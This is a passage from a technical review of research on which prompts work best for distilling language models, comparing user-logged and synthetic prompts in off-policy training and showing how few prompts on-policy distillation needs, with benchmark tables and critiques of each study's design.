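In a smaller test, Kong and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 as the teacher. The MT-Bench score rose from 5.93 to 6.07 with about 10,000 conversations, and from 6.07 to 6.15 with about 24,000. This suggests that the teacher matters less than the prompts.

Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, found a far larger effect. They had more than 50 open models answer the user messages in WildChat. For each of six of these models, they trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 250,000 of its conversations. Only the teacher differed between the six training runs.

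| Test | What it measures | Lowest of six students | Highest of six students |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | a judge's preference on open requests | 13.4 | 41.0 |
| MT-Bench | a judge's score over two turns, out of 10 | 6.03 | 6.86 |
| IFEval | obeying exact formatting rules | 26% | 38% |
| MMLU-Pro | multiple-choice knowledge and reasoning | 29% | 33% |
| GPQA | difficult science questions | 28% | 31% |
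| MATH | competition mathematics | 3% | 6% |

The best student's AlpacaEval 2 score was three times the worst student's. Teacher size was a poor predictor of the score, since the lowest came from the student of the largest teacher, Command R+ with 104 billion parameters. In the experiments so far, only the most extreme prompt changes had effects this large. Comparing two prompt sets with different teachers therefore gives only weak evidence about the prompts. For example, most of the Magpie data's lead over WildChat on AlpacaEval 2 disappeared when a different model wrote the answers.

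The choice of teacher made little difference on the exam-style tests. The six students were within 4 points of each other on MMLU-Pro and within 3 points on GPQA and MATH. Feuer and Hegde conclude that a student learns qualities like clarity and thoroughness from its teacher on almost any conversation, but learns mathematics or factual knowledge only from data chosen for that purpose. In line with this conclusion, their own training mix adds 99,800 exam questions and 20,000 synthetic algebra problems to about 247,000 WildChat conversations.

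The design puts WildChat's longer conversations at a disadvantage. Users wrote their later messages in reply to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but the new teachers gave different answers, so a message like "still broken" could refer to code that no longer appeared in the conversation. Any resulting weakness in multi-turn conversation would be due to the replaced answers rather than the prompts.

### Removing one kind of prompt from a mixture

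Developers usually combine several kinds of prompts. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open training recipe with 939,344 prompts in its first stage. Of these, 100,000 are user messages from WildChat and about 285,000 are synthetic prompts based on personas. GPT-4o wrote most of the synthetic prompts, including mathematics problems, Python exercises and requests with exact formatting rules.

The researchers retrained their 8-billion-parameter model several times, leaving out a different part of the training data each time. Removing WildChat lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score most, and removing the persona prompts lowered the IFEval score most. They conclude that user prompts are important for general chat and that targeted prompts improve particular skills.

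However, the targeted prompts were very close to the test. IFEval checks whether a model obeys rules such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The researchers wrote one or two examples for each of IFEval's 25 types of rule and had GPT-4o produce 29,980 similar requests. Few people ask a chatbot for exactly three paragraphs, so a student trained only on logs would get little practice at following such rules, and users might hardly notice the weakness.

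These experiments also fail two of the conditions for a clean test. Removing WildChat cuts the training set by 11%, and removing the persona prompts cuts it by 30%, because nothing replaces them. The teacher changes too, since GPT-4 answered the WildChat messages while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the persona prompts. The results are useful to someone assembling a similar mixture, but they can't show how well the model would have done with 100,000 synthetic chat requests in place of WildChat.

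### Reasoning problems

Controlled experiments are easier with reasoning problems because a program can check the answers. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments for *OpenThoughts*. To compare sources of questions, they kept the teacher, the student and the number of training examples the same. The best sources included both questions people had posted on Stack Exchange forums and mathematics problems a model had written from existing ones. Using one or two good sources for each subject worked better than mixing many.

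So synthetic questions can compete with human ones in these subjects. The finding about mixtures is harder to reconcile with the argument for varied prompts, but the tests covered only mathematics, code and science. A broader mixture might have improved the student's answers to other kinds of requests.

A trainer also has to decide whether to collect more prompts or more answers to each prompt. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026), a teacher with 4 billion parameters answered 12,000 competition problems eight times each. It solved 8,739 of them at least once and gave 57,380 correct answers in total. The researchers trained five students on all the correct answers, then trained the same students on one correct answer per problem.

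The extra answers made little difference for four of the students, whose scores on a test of 500 similar problems changed by 1.3 points or less. Two of them did slightly better with only one answer per problem. Gemma 2 2B, the weakest student, improved more, from 18.0% with one answer per problem to 23.2% with all of them.

Many of the problems were unnecessary too. In another comparison, Tiwari and colleagues used answers the teacher had written earlier, during its own training. They picked the 519 problems it had solved on every attempt and, for each one, kept the correct answer to which it had given the highest probability. Students averaged 24.3% over four mathematics tests before distillation, 36.6% after training on this set, and 36.9% after training on 10,897 problems with answers picked by the same rule. The small set was used six times in training and the large one twice, so students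 trained on the small set still saw about a seventh as many examples, counting repeats.

The students had probably seen a lot of mathematics in pre-training, and a few hundred worked solutions were enough to get them to use it. Chat requires a much wider range of behaviours, so it would be harder to find 519 user messages that have the same effect.

### Older prompts and other people's prompts

A developer may have collected user prompts a year ago or from people unlike the model's current users. To test how much this matters, Seegmiller and Preum divided WildChat's English conversations in three separate ways, into 12 time periods, 8 groups of users by when they first appeared and how much they wrote, and 9 locations, such as California and Tokyo. They trained one student on prompts from one part and another on prompts that matched the test prompts. GPT-4o compared the two students' answers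 to 100 test prompts in each of 192 such pairings.

Seegmiller and Preum trained 81 mismatched students, one for each combination of 27 training sets and three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They report 4.68 million training prompts, but this figure counts a prompt again for every pairing and base model. They drew the prompts from about 479,000 conversations.

| What differed between training and test | Similarity of the prompts (MAUVE) | Mismatched student lost | Mismatched student won |
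|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The 73% average loss in performance that the abstract reports is the share of comparisons that the mismatched student lost, averaged over the three kinds of mismatch. It doesn't mean the answers became 73% worse.

Older prompts were only somewhat worse than recent ones for training a student. The student trained on older prompts lost 44% of comparisons with the student trained on recent prompts and won 37%, and the gap tended to widen with the age of its prompts. Some of this gap may come from the teacher. WildChat switched to newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 during its 13 months, so the student with recent prompts also learned from a newer teacher's answers.

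The results for user groups and locations are much more dramatic and harder to believe. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a student trained on FLAN instructions still won about 31% of comparisons against one trained on user messages. It would be odd if prompts from other WildChat users were far worse for training than FLAN. Prompts also differed less between user groups than between periods, yet losses were twice as frequent for user groups.

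Near-copies of the test prompts in the training data may explain part of the matched student's advantage. The researchers removed identical prompts but didn't keep each user's prompts together when they split the data, and they noticed that heavy users often reused a template. The matched student could therefore have trained on slight variations of the test prompts. Language may also have affected the location results, since their example from Paris is in French even though they kept only conversations labelled as English. Better answers in some groups can't explain the advantage, because every group served as the training source for tests on every other group, so a group with better answers would have produced wins as well as losses for mismatched students. It is plausible that a mismatch between groups of users hurts a student, but someone should repeat the experiment with different users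 in training and testing before relying on these figures.

The larger student did no better than the smaller one from the same family. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 45% of comparisons over time and 89% across user groups, compared with 44% and 88% for the 7-billion-parameter model. In theory, a student with less capacity should depend more on its prompts, but a twofold difference in size may be too small to show this.

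Every prompt in this experiment came from users, so it doesn't directly compare user prompts with synthetic ones. It does suggest that a given collection of user prompts may not suit every product. If the losses between groups are at least half as large as reported, a developer might do better with synthetic prompts tailored to its own users than with logs from another developer's users.

### Why the result depends on the test

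User prompts tend to look best when a judge compares answers to everyday requests, and targeted prompts when each question has one right answer. The simplest explanation is that students do well on tests that resemble their training data. Synthetic questions modelled on Natural Questions worked better on that test, and prompts built from IFEval's list of rules worked better on IFEval. User messages had the same advantage on Yu and colleagues' main test, because its 800 messages came from the same website as the training set.

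The choice of test can reverse a ranking completely. *Tulu 3* compares its finished 8-billion-parameter model with a Magpie model of the same size.

| Test | Magpie 8B | Tulu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| IFEval | 38.8 | 82.4 |
| MATH | 5.1 | 43.7 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 49.3 | 65.1 |

Magpie beats Tulu 3 on AlpacaEval 2 but does worse on almost every other test. The two models differ in much more than their prompts. Some of the very low scores also reflect answers that weren't in the format the test requires, so Magpie's mathematics score of 5.1 may understate its ability.

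Another problem with tests that rely on a judge is that they partly measure style. Feuer and Hegde counted the formatting in answers to 80 MT-Bench prompts. The teacher Qwen2.5 72B used 135 third-level headings, and its student used 149. The teacher Llama 3.3 70B used 22, and its student used 32. The two teachers score about the same on AlpacaEval 2, but Qwen's student scored 41.0 and Llama's scored 24.9. Feuer and Hegde suggest that a student can raise its score from the judge a lot by giving more thorough and readable answers, even if they are no more factually accurate.

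A student can learn to use headings from nearly any prompt. If much of a chat score depends on such habits, students trained on two prompt sets with the same teacher will get similar scores, even when one set lacks whole kinds of request. This might be one reason Yu and colleagues found such a small gap between user messages and their synthetic copies.

Neither kind of test checks the behaviours most central to the argument for user prompts, such as asking for a missing file. Exam questions and most AlpacaEval requests include everything needed to answer them, so a student that never learned to ask would lose few points on either. Yu and colleagues also caution that AlpacaEval is not an accurate sample of what users ask. Tests with later turns come somewhat closer to checking these behaviours. As Kong and colleagues added training conversations, their students' scores on the first turn of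 MT-Bench levelled off while scores on the second turn kept rising, so a single-turn test would have missed part of the improvement.

A fairer test of the two camps' claims would use logged conversations, including earlier turns and attachments, from a service that supplied neither training set. A judge would pick the better answer, and the test would also check for specific behaviours, such as whether the model notices that an error message is cut off.

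## How few prompts on-policy distillation needs

In the experiments so far, the student usually learned from one stored answer to each prompt. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers itself, and several groups have found that it then needs very few prompts.

The idea that on-policy distillation needs few prompts goes back to an experiment in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), which trained a student on a single randomly chosen mathematics problem for 20 steps. At each step the student wrote 256 answers and the teacher scored every token, for a total of 5,120 scored answers. The student roughly matched its teacher on competition mathematics, even though training repeatedly on one example normally leads a model to memorise it.

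In on-policy distillation, a prompt matters less because it only starts the answer. The teacher scores every token the student generates, so 64 answers of 1,000 tokens give 64,000 scores from a single prompt, and the answers change as the student learns. The student also has no fixed text to memorise. Training on one stored answer can keep raising the probability of that exact text, whereas the on-policy loss reaches zero once the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

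*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) measures how much it helps to train a student on its own answers. It compares two students that handle both images and text, trained on the same 25,600 prompts in the same order, with the same teachers. The average test score rose from 67.6 to 68.6 when the teachers had written all the answers in advance, and to 69.8 when the student wrote its own.

Whether more prompts help can depend on whether the student keeps writing new answers during training. Song and Zheng describe a study in which a larger prompt set hurt the student when it trained on frozen answers from its initial version, but helped when it kept writing new ones. They warn that the runs used unequal numbers of tokens and that each configuration ran only once.

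### Training on one to sixteen problems

Three studies from 2026 tested small prompt sets on the same pair of models. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. The teacher, JustRL, was the same model after further reinforcement learning on mathematics. All three studies took their prompts from DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 competition problems.

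Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, trained a student on one problem for 300 steps with 64 answers per step. Its average score on three mathematics tests rose from about 59 to 68.5, compared with 69.8 for a student trained on the full bank of problems. Students from the Llama and OLMo families, trained the same way, gained about 12 points each on two of the tests. In coding, instruction following and tool use, training on one prompt closed 64 to 73% of the gap between student and teacher.

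Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free On-Policy Distillation*, added a second pair, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?*, trained 24 students on one problem each to see how much the choice of problem matters. The scores in the table are averages over different sets of mathematics tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

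| Study | Teacher | One prompt's share of the full bank's gain | Score with a few prompts | Score with the full bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | JustRL | 67 or 87% | 70.9 (16 prompts) | 70.8 |
| Li and colleagues | JustRL | 62% | 56.3 (8 prompts) | 56.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3 30B | 84% | 47.7 (8 prompts) | 47.4 |
| Hou and colleagues | JustRL | 50 to 82% | 53.6 (8 hard prompts) | 53.7 |

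Eight or sixteen problems therefore did as well as 17,000. One problem did noticeably worse, though how much worse depended on the training setup. Fu and colleagues got their higher figure when the loss used the teacher's scores for the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position, and their lower figure when it used only the score for the token the student generated.

These comparisons also depend on when training stops. In Fu and colleagues' longer run, the student with one problem stayed at about 68.4 through step 1,000, while the student with the full bank rose to 72.1, so the gap grew from 1.3 points to 3.7. The student with 16 problems matched the one with the full bank at step 300, but a gap might also open between them with longer training. Li and colleagues report the best score each student reached at any point in training, which would hide a later difference.

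On-policy distillation can still take a lot of computation when it uses few prompts. Fu and colleagues' 300 steps required 19,200 answers, and the 279 steps in Hou and colleagues' study required about 143,000, regardless of how many problems the student was working on. Using few prompts saves a developer the effort of collecting more, but the student still has to write all of these answers and the teacher has to score them.

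The models don't even need to be able to solve the problem. The student failed Fu and colleagues' hardest problem on every attempt through 300 steps, yet it improved about as much on the tests as it did with an easy one. Hou and colleagues used several problems that the teacher had also failed in all 16 of its attempts. Reinforcement learning based on whether answers are right would learn nothing from such problems, but the teacher can still rate one possible next word above another partway through a failed solution.

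Hou and colleagues found that, after training on one problem, the words whose probabilities moved closest to the teacher's were mostly ones that organise reasoning, such as "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Because". The student had apparently learned a way of working through problems that would be useful on almost any of them. Consistent with this, students trained on a single hard mathematics problem averaged 40.5% on a coding test, up from 32.4% before training and close to the 42.2% of a student trained on the full bank. Li and colleagues found that training on coding also improved mathematics. When they replaced 1,000 mathematics problems with 1,000 coding problems, filtered to remove mathematical ones, students kept 96% and 92% of their gains in mathematics.

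Hou and colleagues recommend choosing hard problems, since training on eight random ones gave a score of 52.1. But hard problems help largely because they lead to longer answers. When the researchers cut all answers off at 1,024 tokens, one hard problem's lead over an easy one shrank from 3.9 points to 0.5. Song and Zheng add that this doesn't settle whether the later parts of a long answer are especially useful or the student just benefits from more tokens.

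### How Fu and colleagues measured state coverage

To explain why one problem is so effective, Fu and colleagues measured state coverage, the share of the states visited in training on the full bank that a smaller prompt set also reaches. They had to group similar states because two answers almost never share an exact state beyond their first few words.

They took five answers from each of the first 500 steps of training on the full bank, and eight evenly spaced positions from each answer. Each position gives one state. They represented it by the teacher's final-layer vector, the list of numbers from which the teacher predicts the next token. States with similar vectors are ones the teacher treats in similar ways. The researchers compressed the vectors from three of every five answers to 50 numbers each and sorted them into K = 200 clusters. For any other training run, they assigned each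 sampled state s to its nearest cluster c(s) and counted the clusters reached:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S) = \frac{1}{K}\,\big|\{c(s) : s \in S\}\big|$$

Here S is the set of states sampled from that run. The held-out answers from the full-bank run reached all 200 clusters, so a score of 100% is attainable. Training on one problem reached 65.9% by step 100 and 71.5% (143 clusters) in the end. Training on sixteen problems, each from a different area of mathematics, reached 98.9%.

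The 71.5% figure depends on the number of clusters used to divide the states. With 500 clusters, it falls to 56.4%, compared with 90.4% for 16 problems and 95.6% for the held-out answers. The method also assigns every state to a cluster, even when it fits poorly. About 17% of the states from the one-problem run were further from the reference states than 95% of the held-out states were. The method also counts a cluster the same whether the student visits it once or constantly.

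Coverage is only loosely related to test scores. Fu and colleagues compared training on one problem, on 16 problems of the same kind, and on 16 of different kinds. The single problem reached about 72% of the clusters, and the student scored 66.9. The 16 similar problems reached about 77%, for a score of 69.9, and the 16 varied problems reached about 99%, for a score of 70.9. The score therefore rose three points as coverage grew by five percentage points, but only one more point as coverage grew by another 22. Something besides the number of clusters must matter, perhaps how often the student visits them.

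Li and colleagues used a different measure: how well the teacher's corrections on new problems can be rebuilt by combining its corrections on the training problems. They kept the student fixed to isolate the effect of repeated sampling. One answer to one problem scored 0.114 out of 1, and 4,096 answers to the same problem scored 0.507. Spreading the 4,096 answers over eight problems added 0.141, and going from eight problems to 1,024 added only about 0.08 more. This supports the finding that the first few prompts help far more than later ones, although by this measure even 4,096 answers to one problem leave about half of the teacher's corrections unaccounted for.

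Both measures use mathematics problems as their reference, so a prompt set that covers 98.9% of the states in mathematical reasoning may cover almost none of the states that follow when a user writes "cancel it pls" after a long exchange about delivery dates.

### Problems that the teacher generates

If eight problems are enough, a teacher could presumably write them. Li and colleagues tested this by giving each teacher an instruction that began "Create one new, challenging math problem about" and named one of 16 topics, such as geometry or probability, without examples. They made 1,024 requests with four outputs each, then removed duplicates, fragments and outputs without a usable question. They didn't check whether the problems made sense or had an answer. About 3,800 problems remained from JustRL, including one about seating eight people around a table so that two of them aren't neighbours.

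With the JustRL teacher, a random 64 of these problems gave a score of 56.61, and the full bank gave 56.41. With the larger Qwen3 teacher, the scores were 49.16 and 47.36. Leaving the topic out of the instruction changed the scores by between −0.6 and +1.5 points. These results are probably the best evidence in this field that a developer can do without any human prompts. The generator saw no logs, seeds or target questions, so this isn't a hybrid method. However, the instruction does name the subject, which anyone distilling a mathematics model already knows. A developer who doesn't know what users will ask can't write the corresponding instruction.

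Li and colleagues then distilled three teachers into one student with 3 billion parameters. One teacher specialised in mathematics, one in coding and one in following explicit instructions, and each wrote questions in its own field. The comparison set had 7,458 problems and tasks from an existing training collection.

| Training questions | Mathematics | Coding | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
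| None (student before training) | 15.8 | 15.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 generated | 23.4 | 19.6 | 45.9 |
| 64 generated | 22.6 | 20.9 | 47.5 |
| 1,000 generated | 23.9 | 21.2 | 48.9 |
| 7,458 from the existing collection | 23.0 | 21.7 | 48.8 |

Generated questions again did as well as the existing ones overall, but the student needed more of them. With only two mathematics problems in the set of eight, the student already did as well in mathematics as with the existing collection. The two coding problems and four instruction-following tasks gave only about two thirds of the gains that the existing collection gave in those areas. Mathematics may therefore need fewer prompts than the other subjects, which is a reason for caution about results obtained mostly in mathematics.

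Fu and colleagues found a smaller difference in a similar experiment with other teachers. Sixteen prompts per field matched full training, with average scores of 52.9 and 52.8, while one prompt per field averaged 50.1. They chose the sixteen prompts to be as different from each other as possible, whereas Li and colleagues sampled theirs at random.

### User messages and empty prompts as training material

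Fu and colleagues also replaced the mathematics problems with prompts that had little or nothing to do with mathematics, keeping the same student, teacher and tests. One replacement was 192,824 WildChat messages, mostly in English, from people chatting, asking for stories, setting up role-play or wanting text rewritten. A conservative automatic filter classed 0.17% of them as related to mathematics and 2.63% as related to code.

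The other two replacements were templates that stated no problem. One was an empty user message followed by the marker that opens the student's reasoning. The other added a line of general instructions for the subject.

Training on real mathematics problems raised the average score from 59.1 to 69.8. The three replacements scored nearly as high, with WildChat about a point behind, and used a third to a half as many tokens. In a similar test on coding with a different teacher, the final scores for the four kinds of prompt were within 1.7 points of each other. Over 500 steps, the student wrote 277 million tokens in response to coding problems and 18 million in response to the empty template.

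This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing user prompts, and it shows that a student can get better at mathematics by practising on requests for stories. But the researchers scored the students only on mathematics and code. The mathematics teacher was a copy of the student with extra training in mathematics, so it mainly taught a better way of reasoning, which can presumably show up in any long answer. The argument for user prompts concerns the opposite case, in which the teacher is better at handling people's requests and the student has practised on something else. To test that, researchers would have to use a teacher that is good at conversation, train some students on mathematics problems and others on WildChat, and compare them on messages from users.

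Results with the empty template depend on the student. Li and colleagues tried empty prompts on three students and read 1,024 answers from each before training. DeepSeek's small model, which Fu and colleagues used, often made up a problem, in one case about asymptotes, and then tried to solve it. The third column below shows how much of the gain from full training each student kept when trained on empty prompts.

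| Student | Answers in which it posed its own question | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-Distill 1.5B | 62.0% | 95.6% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 11.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.1% | 7.4% |

Three students with different teachers are too few to establish a trend, but the explanation is plausible. The Qwen3 student responded to an empty message by asking the user for a question. That reply contained no mathematics, so the student couldn't learn any from the teacher. Fu and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a template that closed the reasoning section immediately, because the student then wrote short remarks that they couldn't train on.

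An empty prompt therefore works when the student writes the missing content itself. This fits the argument that a teacher shows a behaviour only when something elicits it, but in on-policy distillation the student's own text can elicit it.

### Students and subjects that need more

In most of these experiments, the teacher is what *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) calls a continuation of the student, a model made by training the student further. JustRL has 1.5 billion parameters, the same number as its student, so distilling it doesn't produce a smaller model. The theorem on subliminal learning also gives a reason to expect unusual carry-over from teacher to student in such pairs, because both start from the same parameters.

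A shared starting point can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues' Qwen3 student did as well with eight problems as with the full bank, and its teacher was a separate, much larger model. But that student had already been fully trained as an assistant. Hou and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher with two Qwen3 base models, which had only learned to continue text. The smaller student rose from 6.3 to 22.5 with the full bank, 21.3 with eight hard problems and 19.0 with eight random ones. The larger student reached 30.8, 29.2 and 27.0 with the same three sets. With eight random problems, both students scored more than three points lower than with the full bank, compared with 1.6 points lower for the DeepSeek student. A student with more left to learn seems to need more prompts, or at least better ones.

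On-policy distillation may be unable to teach some things at all. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), four students trained for three passes over 20,000 prompts. All four learned to give the exact answer more than 95% of the time when the task required a new skill, but none got beyond about 30% when it required facts they had never learned. The teacher gave the right digits high probability, but the student spread its probability over candidates it couldn't tell apart. On-policy distillation would therefore be a poor way to teach a small model a shop's return policy, however many prompts were used.

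The clearest evidence that the kind of prompt can matter comes from image generation. In *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen-Image into a version that produces a picture in four steps instead of dozens. They trained each student on a single category of prompts and scored it on a general benchmark with a maximum score of 1. Part of the benchmark checks whether text in the picture is correct.

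| Training prompts | Overall, 1 prompt | Overall, 300 prompts | Overall, 30,000 prompts | Writing, 1 prompt | Writing, 30,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures containing text | 0.538 | 0.541 | 0.541 | 0.939 | 0.961 |
| Portraits | 0.484 | 0.540 | 0.537 | 0.610 | 0.903 |
| Objects | 0.493 | 0.534 | 0.532 | 0.636 | 0.907 |
| Nature | 0.418 | 0.513 | 0.517 | 0.407 | 0.830 |

For pictures containing text, one prompt did almost as well as 30,000, but for nature scenes it did far worse than 30,000. In every category 300 prompts were about as good as 30,000, so a large collection is unnecessary here too. But the student trained on 30,000 nature prompts still rendered text worse than the student trained on a single prompt that called for text. Its score of 0.830 is nevertheless much better than one would expect if nothing carried over, since few landscapes contain any text.

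Zhang and colleagues also trained video models on one prompt each. The models responded sensibly to new prompts, but one trained on a prompt about a blooming desert kept putting similar dot-like patterns into unrelated scenes. A student language model might pick up a similar habit, such as numbering its steps, and tests that check only the final answer wouldn't reveal it.

### Behaviour that mathematics and coding tests miss

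None of the language studies tests how a student replies to ordinary people. The closest test is Multi-IF, a benchmark Fu and colleagues used for instruction following. In its three-turn conversations, the user adds requirements that a program can check. Training on one prompt closed 66% of the gap to the teacher on the last turn. That is encouraging for short conversations with explicit rules, but the teacher had only learned to satisfy such rules, not to converse better in general.

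The results may not extend to conversation, partly because the answers there are often much shorter. A competition problem leads to thousands of tokens of reasoning, in which the student can make many different mistakes and recover from them. When a user writes "still broken", the right answer may be a single sentence asking for the rest of the error message. Sampling 64 such answers would give perhaps a thousand states, most of them similar. Song and Zheng cite a case in which instruction following made up about a fifth of the prompts in a mixed training set but only 1% of the tokens, because the answers in mathematics and coding were much longer.

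Another reason is that behaviour toward users often depends on what the prompt contains. A student working on algebra can make mistakes that call for the word "Wait", but half an error log or a request for help with something dangerous has to come from the prompt. A student trained on 16 algebra problems might still ask for the rest of the log if it learned to do so earlier, but distillation wouldn't have given it any practice. The same applies to refusals, where the student has to learn which requests its teacher turns down and which merely sound alarming.

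Long conversations pose a similar difficulty. By the tenth message, a state includes nine earlier messages, about half of them from the user. As the student changes, it can generate new replies, but the user's messages stay the same unless a person or a user model writes new ones. The stored messages may then no longer fit the student's answers, a problem that also affected Feuer and Hegde's WildChat conversations.

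Of these behaviours, tone is the most likely to transfer with only a few prompts. A teacher that is warmer or briefer than its student will show this in almost any conversation, so a handful of varied prompts might convey most of the difference. Tang and colleagues similarly found that a few hundred texts conveyed most of a general preference. But 16 mathematics problems would be poorly suited to teaching warmth, and a teacher's tone with someone who is upset may appear only when the user in a prompt sounds upset.

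## Which prompts work best for a given teacher and student

On-policy distillation may need only a few prompts, but they have to be suitable. *Beyond Prompt Count* compares sets of 48 prompts from different sources. In one experiment, the teacher was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and the student was one with 4 billion. The student's average score on four sets of competition problems rose from 15.5 to 42.8 after training on prompts from the harder levels of DeepMath, a large bank of mathematics problems. With prompts from GSM8K, a bank of school word problems, it rose to 31.1. Even a single DeepMath problem raised it to 37.3.

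The school problems in GSM8K have short solutions, so the student trained on 1.2 million tokens with GSM8K, compared with 16.6 million with DeepMath. The researchers then trained another student on GSM8K for 16.1 million tokens. Its mathematics score was still only 31.6, so the amount of text doesn't explain the gap.

The student could still learn from hard problems when most of the training set was easy. In a slightly longer training run, the researchers replaced four of the 48 easy GSM8K problems with hard DeepMath problems, and the average score rose from 33.9 to 40.0. Training on those four alone also gave 40.0, so the other 44 had no measurable effect. Removing GSM8K from a larger pool of three sources made no consistent difference either.

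The choice of prompt matters most when the student trains on only one. In an experiment with a teacher trained on code, the student averaged 53.3 on three coding tests before training and 61.9 after training on all 22,618 prompts. Five students, each trained on a single prompt, scored between 50.0 and 61.4. The worst prompt asked for a program that outputs A + B if A divides B, and B − A otherwise. A prompt about counting paths through a small graph gave 60.6.

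The student trained on the worst prompt improved to 55.2 after 25 steps and then declined. The problem in that prompt needs only a couple of lines of code, so training may have kept adjusting the student on the same few states. Another 100 steps on a good set of 48 prompts reversed the harm and raised the score to 63.2.

### How the teacher changes the best source

To test whether some prompts are better regardless of the teacher, the researchers changed the teacher and kept the same two sets of 48 prompts. For the teachers, they trained one copy of Qwen3-4B further on mathematics and another on code. The student was the original Qwen3-4B. The table gives the student's score on the mathematics tests.

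| Teacher | DeepMath problems | Coding problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trained further on mathematics | 46.51 | 30.89 |
| Trained further on code | 24.84 | 34.06 |

With the code teacher, the student learned more mathematics from coding problems than from mathematics problems. The same reversal appeared on tests of science and coding, and in all five repetitions with different prompts or training seeds. This fits the argument that a teacher shows a behaviour only when a prompt elicits it, since the code teacher presumably differs most from the student when writing code. But the two teachers also had different training histories, so the difference in subject may not be the only cause.

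Even with one teacher, the best source of prompts depends on the skill. A third teacher had trained on a mixture of mathematics, science, code, tool use and instruction following. Distilling from this teacher on 48 instruction-following prompts raised the student's score on IFBench, a test of obeying explicit rules, from 30.4 to 42.6. But it also lowered the student's score on a coding test from 81.5 to 68.3 and shortened its average answer there from 976 tokens to 133. A developer who distils on one kind of request and tests only on that kind would miss losses like these.

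With the same teacher, coding prompts raised the student's score on difficult science questions from 45.5 to 61.8, although the teacher scored only 45.3. The student's answers to these questions grew from 458 tokens to 3,432, so it had apparently learned to reason at greater length. Longer answers didn't always mean better scores in the other experiments, but this result shows that a student can gain from a prompt set without copying its teacher closely.

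Some teachers may do little to improve a particular student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student on the same set of competition problems with two teachers of similar mathematical ability. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to JustRL, the further-trained copy of the student used in the few-prompt studies. It didn't improve at all with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from DeepSeek's own series.

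Li and colleagues suggest that distillation works only if the teacher has learned something the student's training didn't include and the two models reason in compatible ways. They measured compatibility by listing the 16 most likely next tokens for each model and counting how many appeared on both lists. In the successful run, the overlap rose from 72% to 91%. Training only on the shared tokens worked nearly as well as training on the student's whole list, while training on tokens found on just one list worked much worse.

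### Prompts from the teacher's own training

The same researchers tested whether prompts that the teacher has already seen work better. First they changed only the instructions around each problem. One version asked for the answer on a final line after the word "Answer". The other asked the student to reason step by step and put the answer in a box, as in JustRL's training. The second version gave higher scores on all three mathematics tests.

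Li and colleagues also tested how the choice of problems affects the student. Their teacher had trained on DAPO-Math-17K, and they trained the student on either that dataset or an equally large part of DeepMath with no problems in common. The student did better when trained on the teacher's own dataset, but its next-token predictions also became much more concentrated, which can leave it fewer alternatives to explore. The researchers therefore recommend mixing in prompts from outside the teacher's training data.

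The second experiment used only one teacher, so DAPO-Math-17K may be a better problem bank in general. *Beyond Prompt Count* gives some evidence that the match between teacher and problems matters. With JustRL, which had also trained on DAPO-Math-17K, four problems from that bank worked as well as 3,840 from DeepMath, and both gave a score of 32.55. With the 30-billion-parameter teacher, whose training problems are unknown, 48 DeepMath problems worked slightly better than 48 from DAPO-Math-17K.

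The prompts probably don't have to be the same ones the teacher saw. In a controlled coding experiment, researchers compared prompts from the teacher's reinforcement learning with unused prompts from the same mixture of sources, and the scores were 45.26 and 45.28, respectively. This suggests that a trainer can get the benefit from similar problems, provided they know what kind the teacher trained on.

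If these results hold more widely, the most useful prompt distribution may be the one the teacher was trained on. It need not resemble user traffic, and in these experiments it consisted of competition problems and coding tasks. A company that distils its own model has those prompts, but an outsider usually doesn't, especially if the teacher is a commercial model. Collecting user requests would help an outsider approximate them only to the extent that the teacher was trained on similar requests. With an open model, an outsider might recover similar prompts by having the model write user messages without seeds, as *Magpie* does.

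Li and colleagues tested only mathematics, where a teacher's training problems closely resemble the test problems. A chatbot's teacher might handle customer complaints well even if it trained mostly on exercises. The teacher's training prompts would then be a poor choice for a student that has to handle complaints.

### Prompts on which teacher and student disagree

A trainer who doesn't know the teacher's training prompts can still test which prompts the teacher and student respond to differently. If the student already responds to a prompt exactly as the teacher does, the divergence in the loss is zero and the student learns nothing from it. Jung and colleagues conclude that a prompt is valuable only to the extent that it reveals a difference between the two models.

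Answer divergence measures the gap between teacher and student on a question by comparing their final answers, because harmless differences in wording could dominate a comparison of whole texts. The teacher and student each answer the question 16 times, and a third model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The answer divergence is the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions, with the student's first. If the student answers "12" half the time and "15" half the time while the teacher always answers "12", the divergence is positive even though both models can get the question right.

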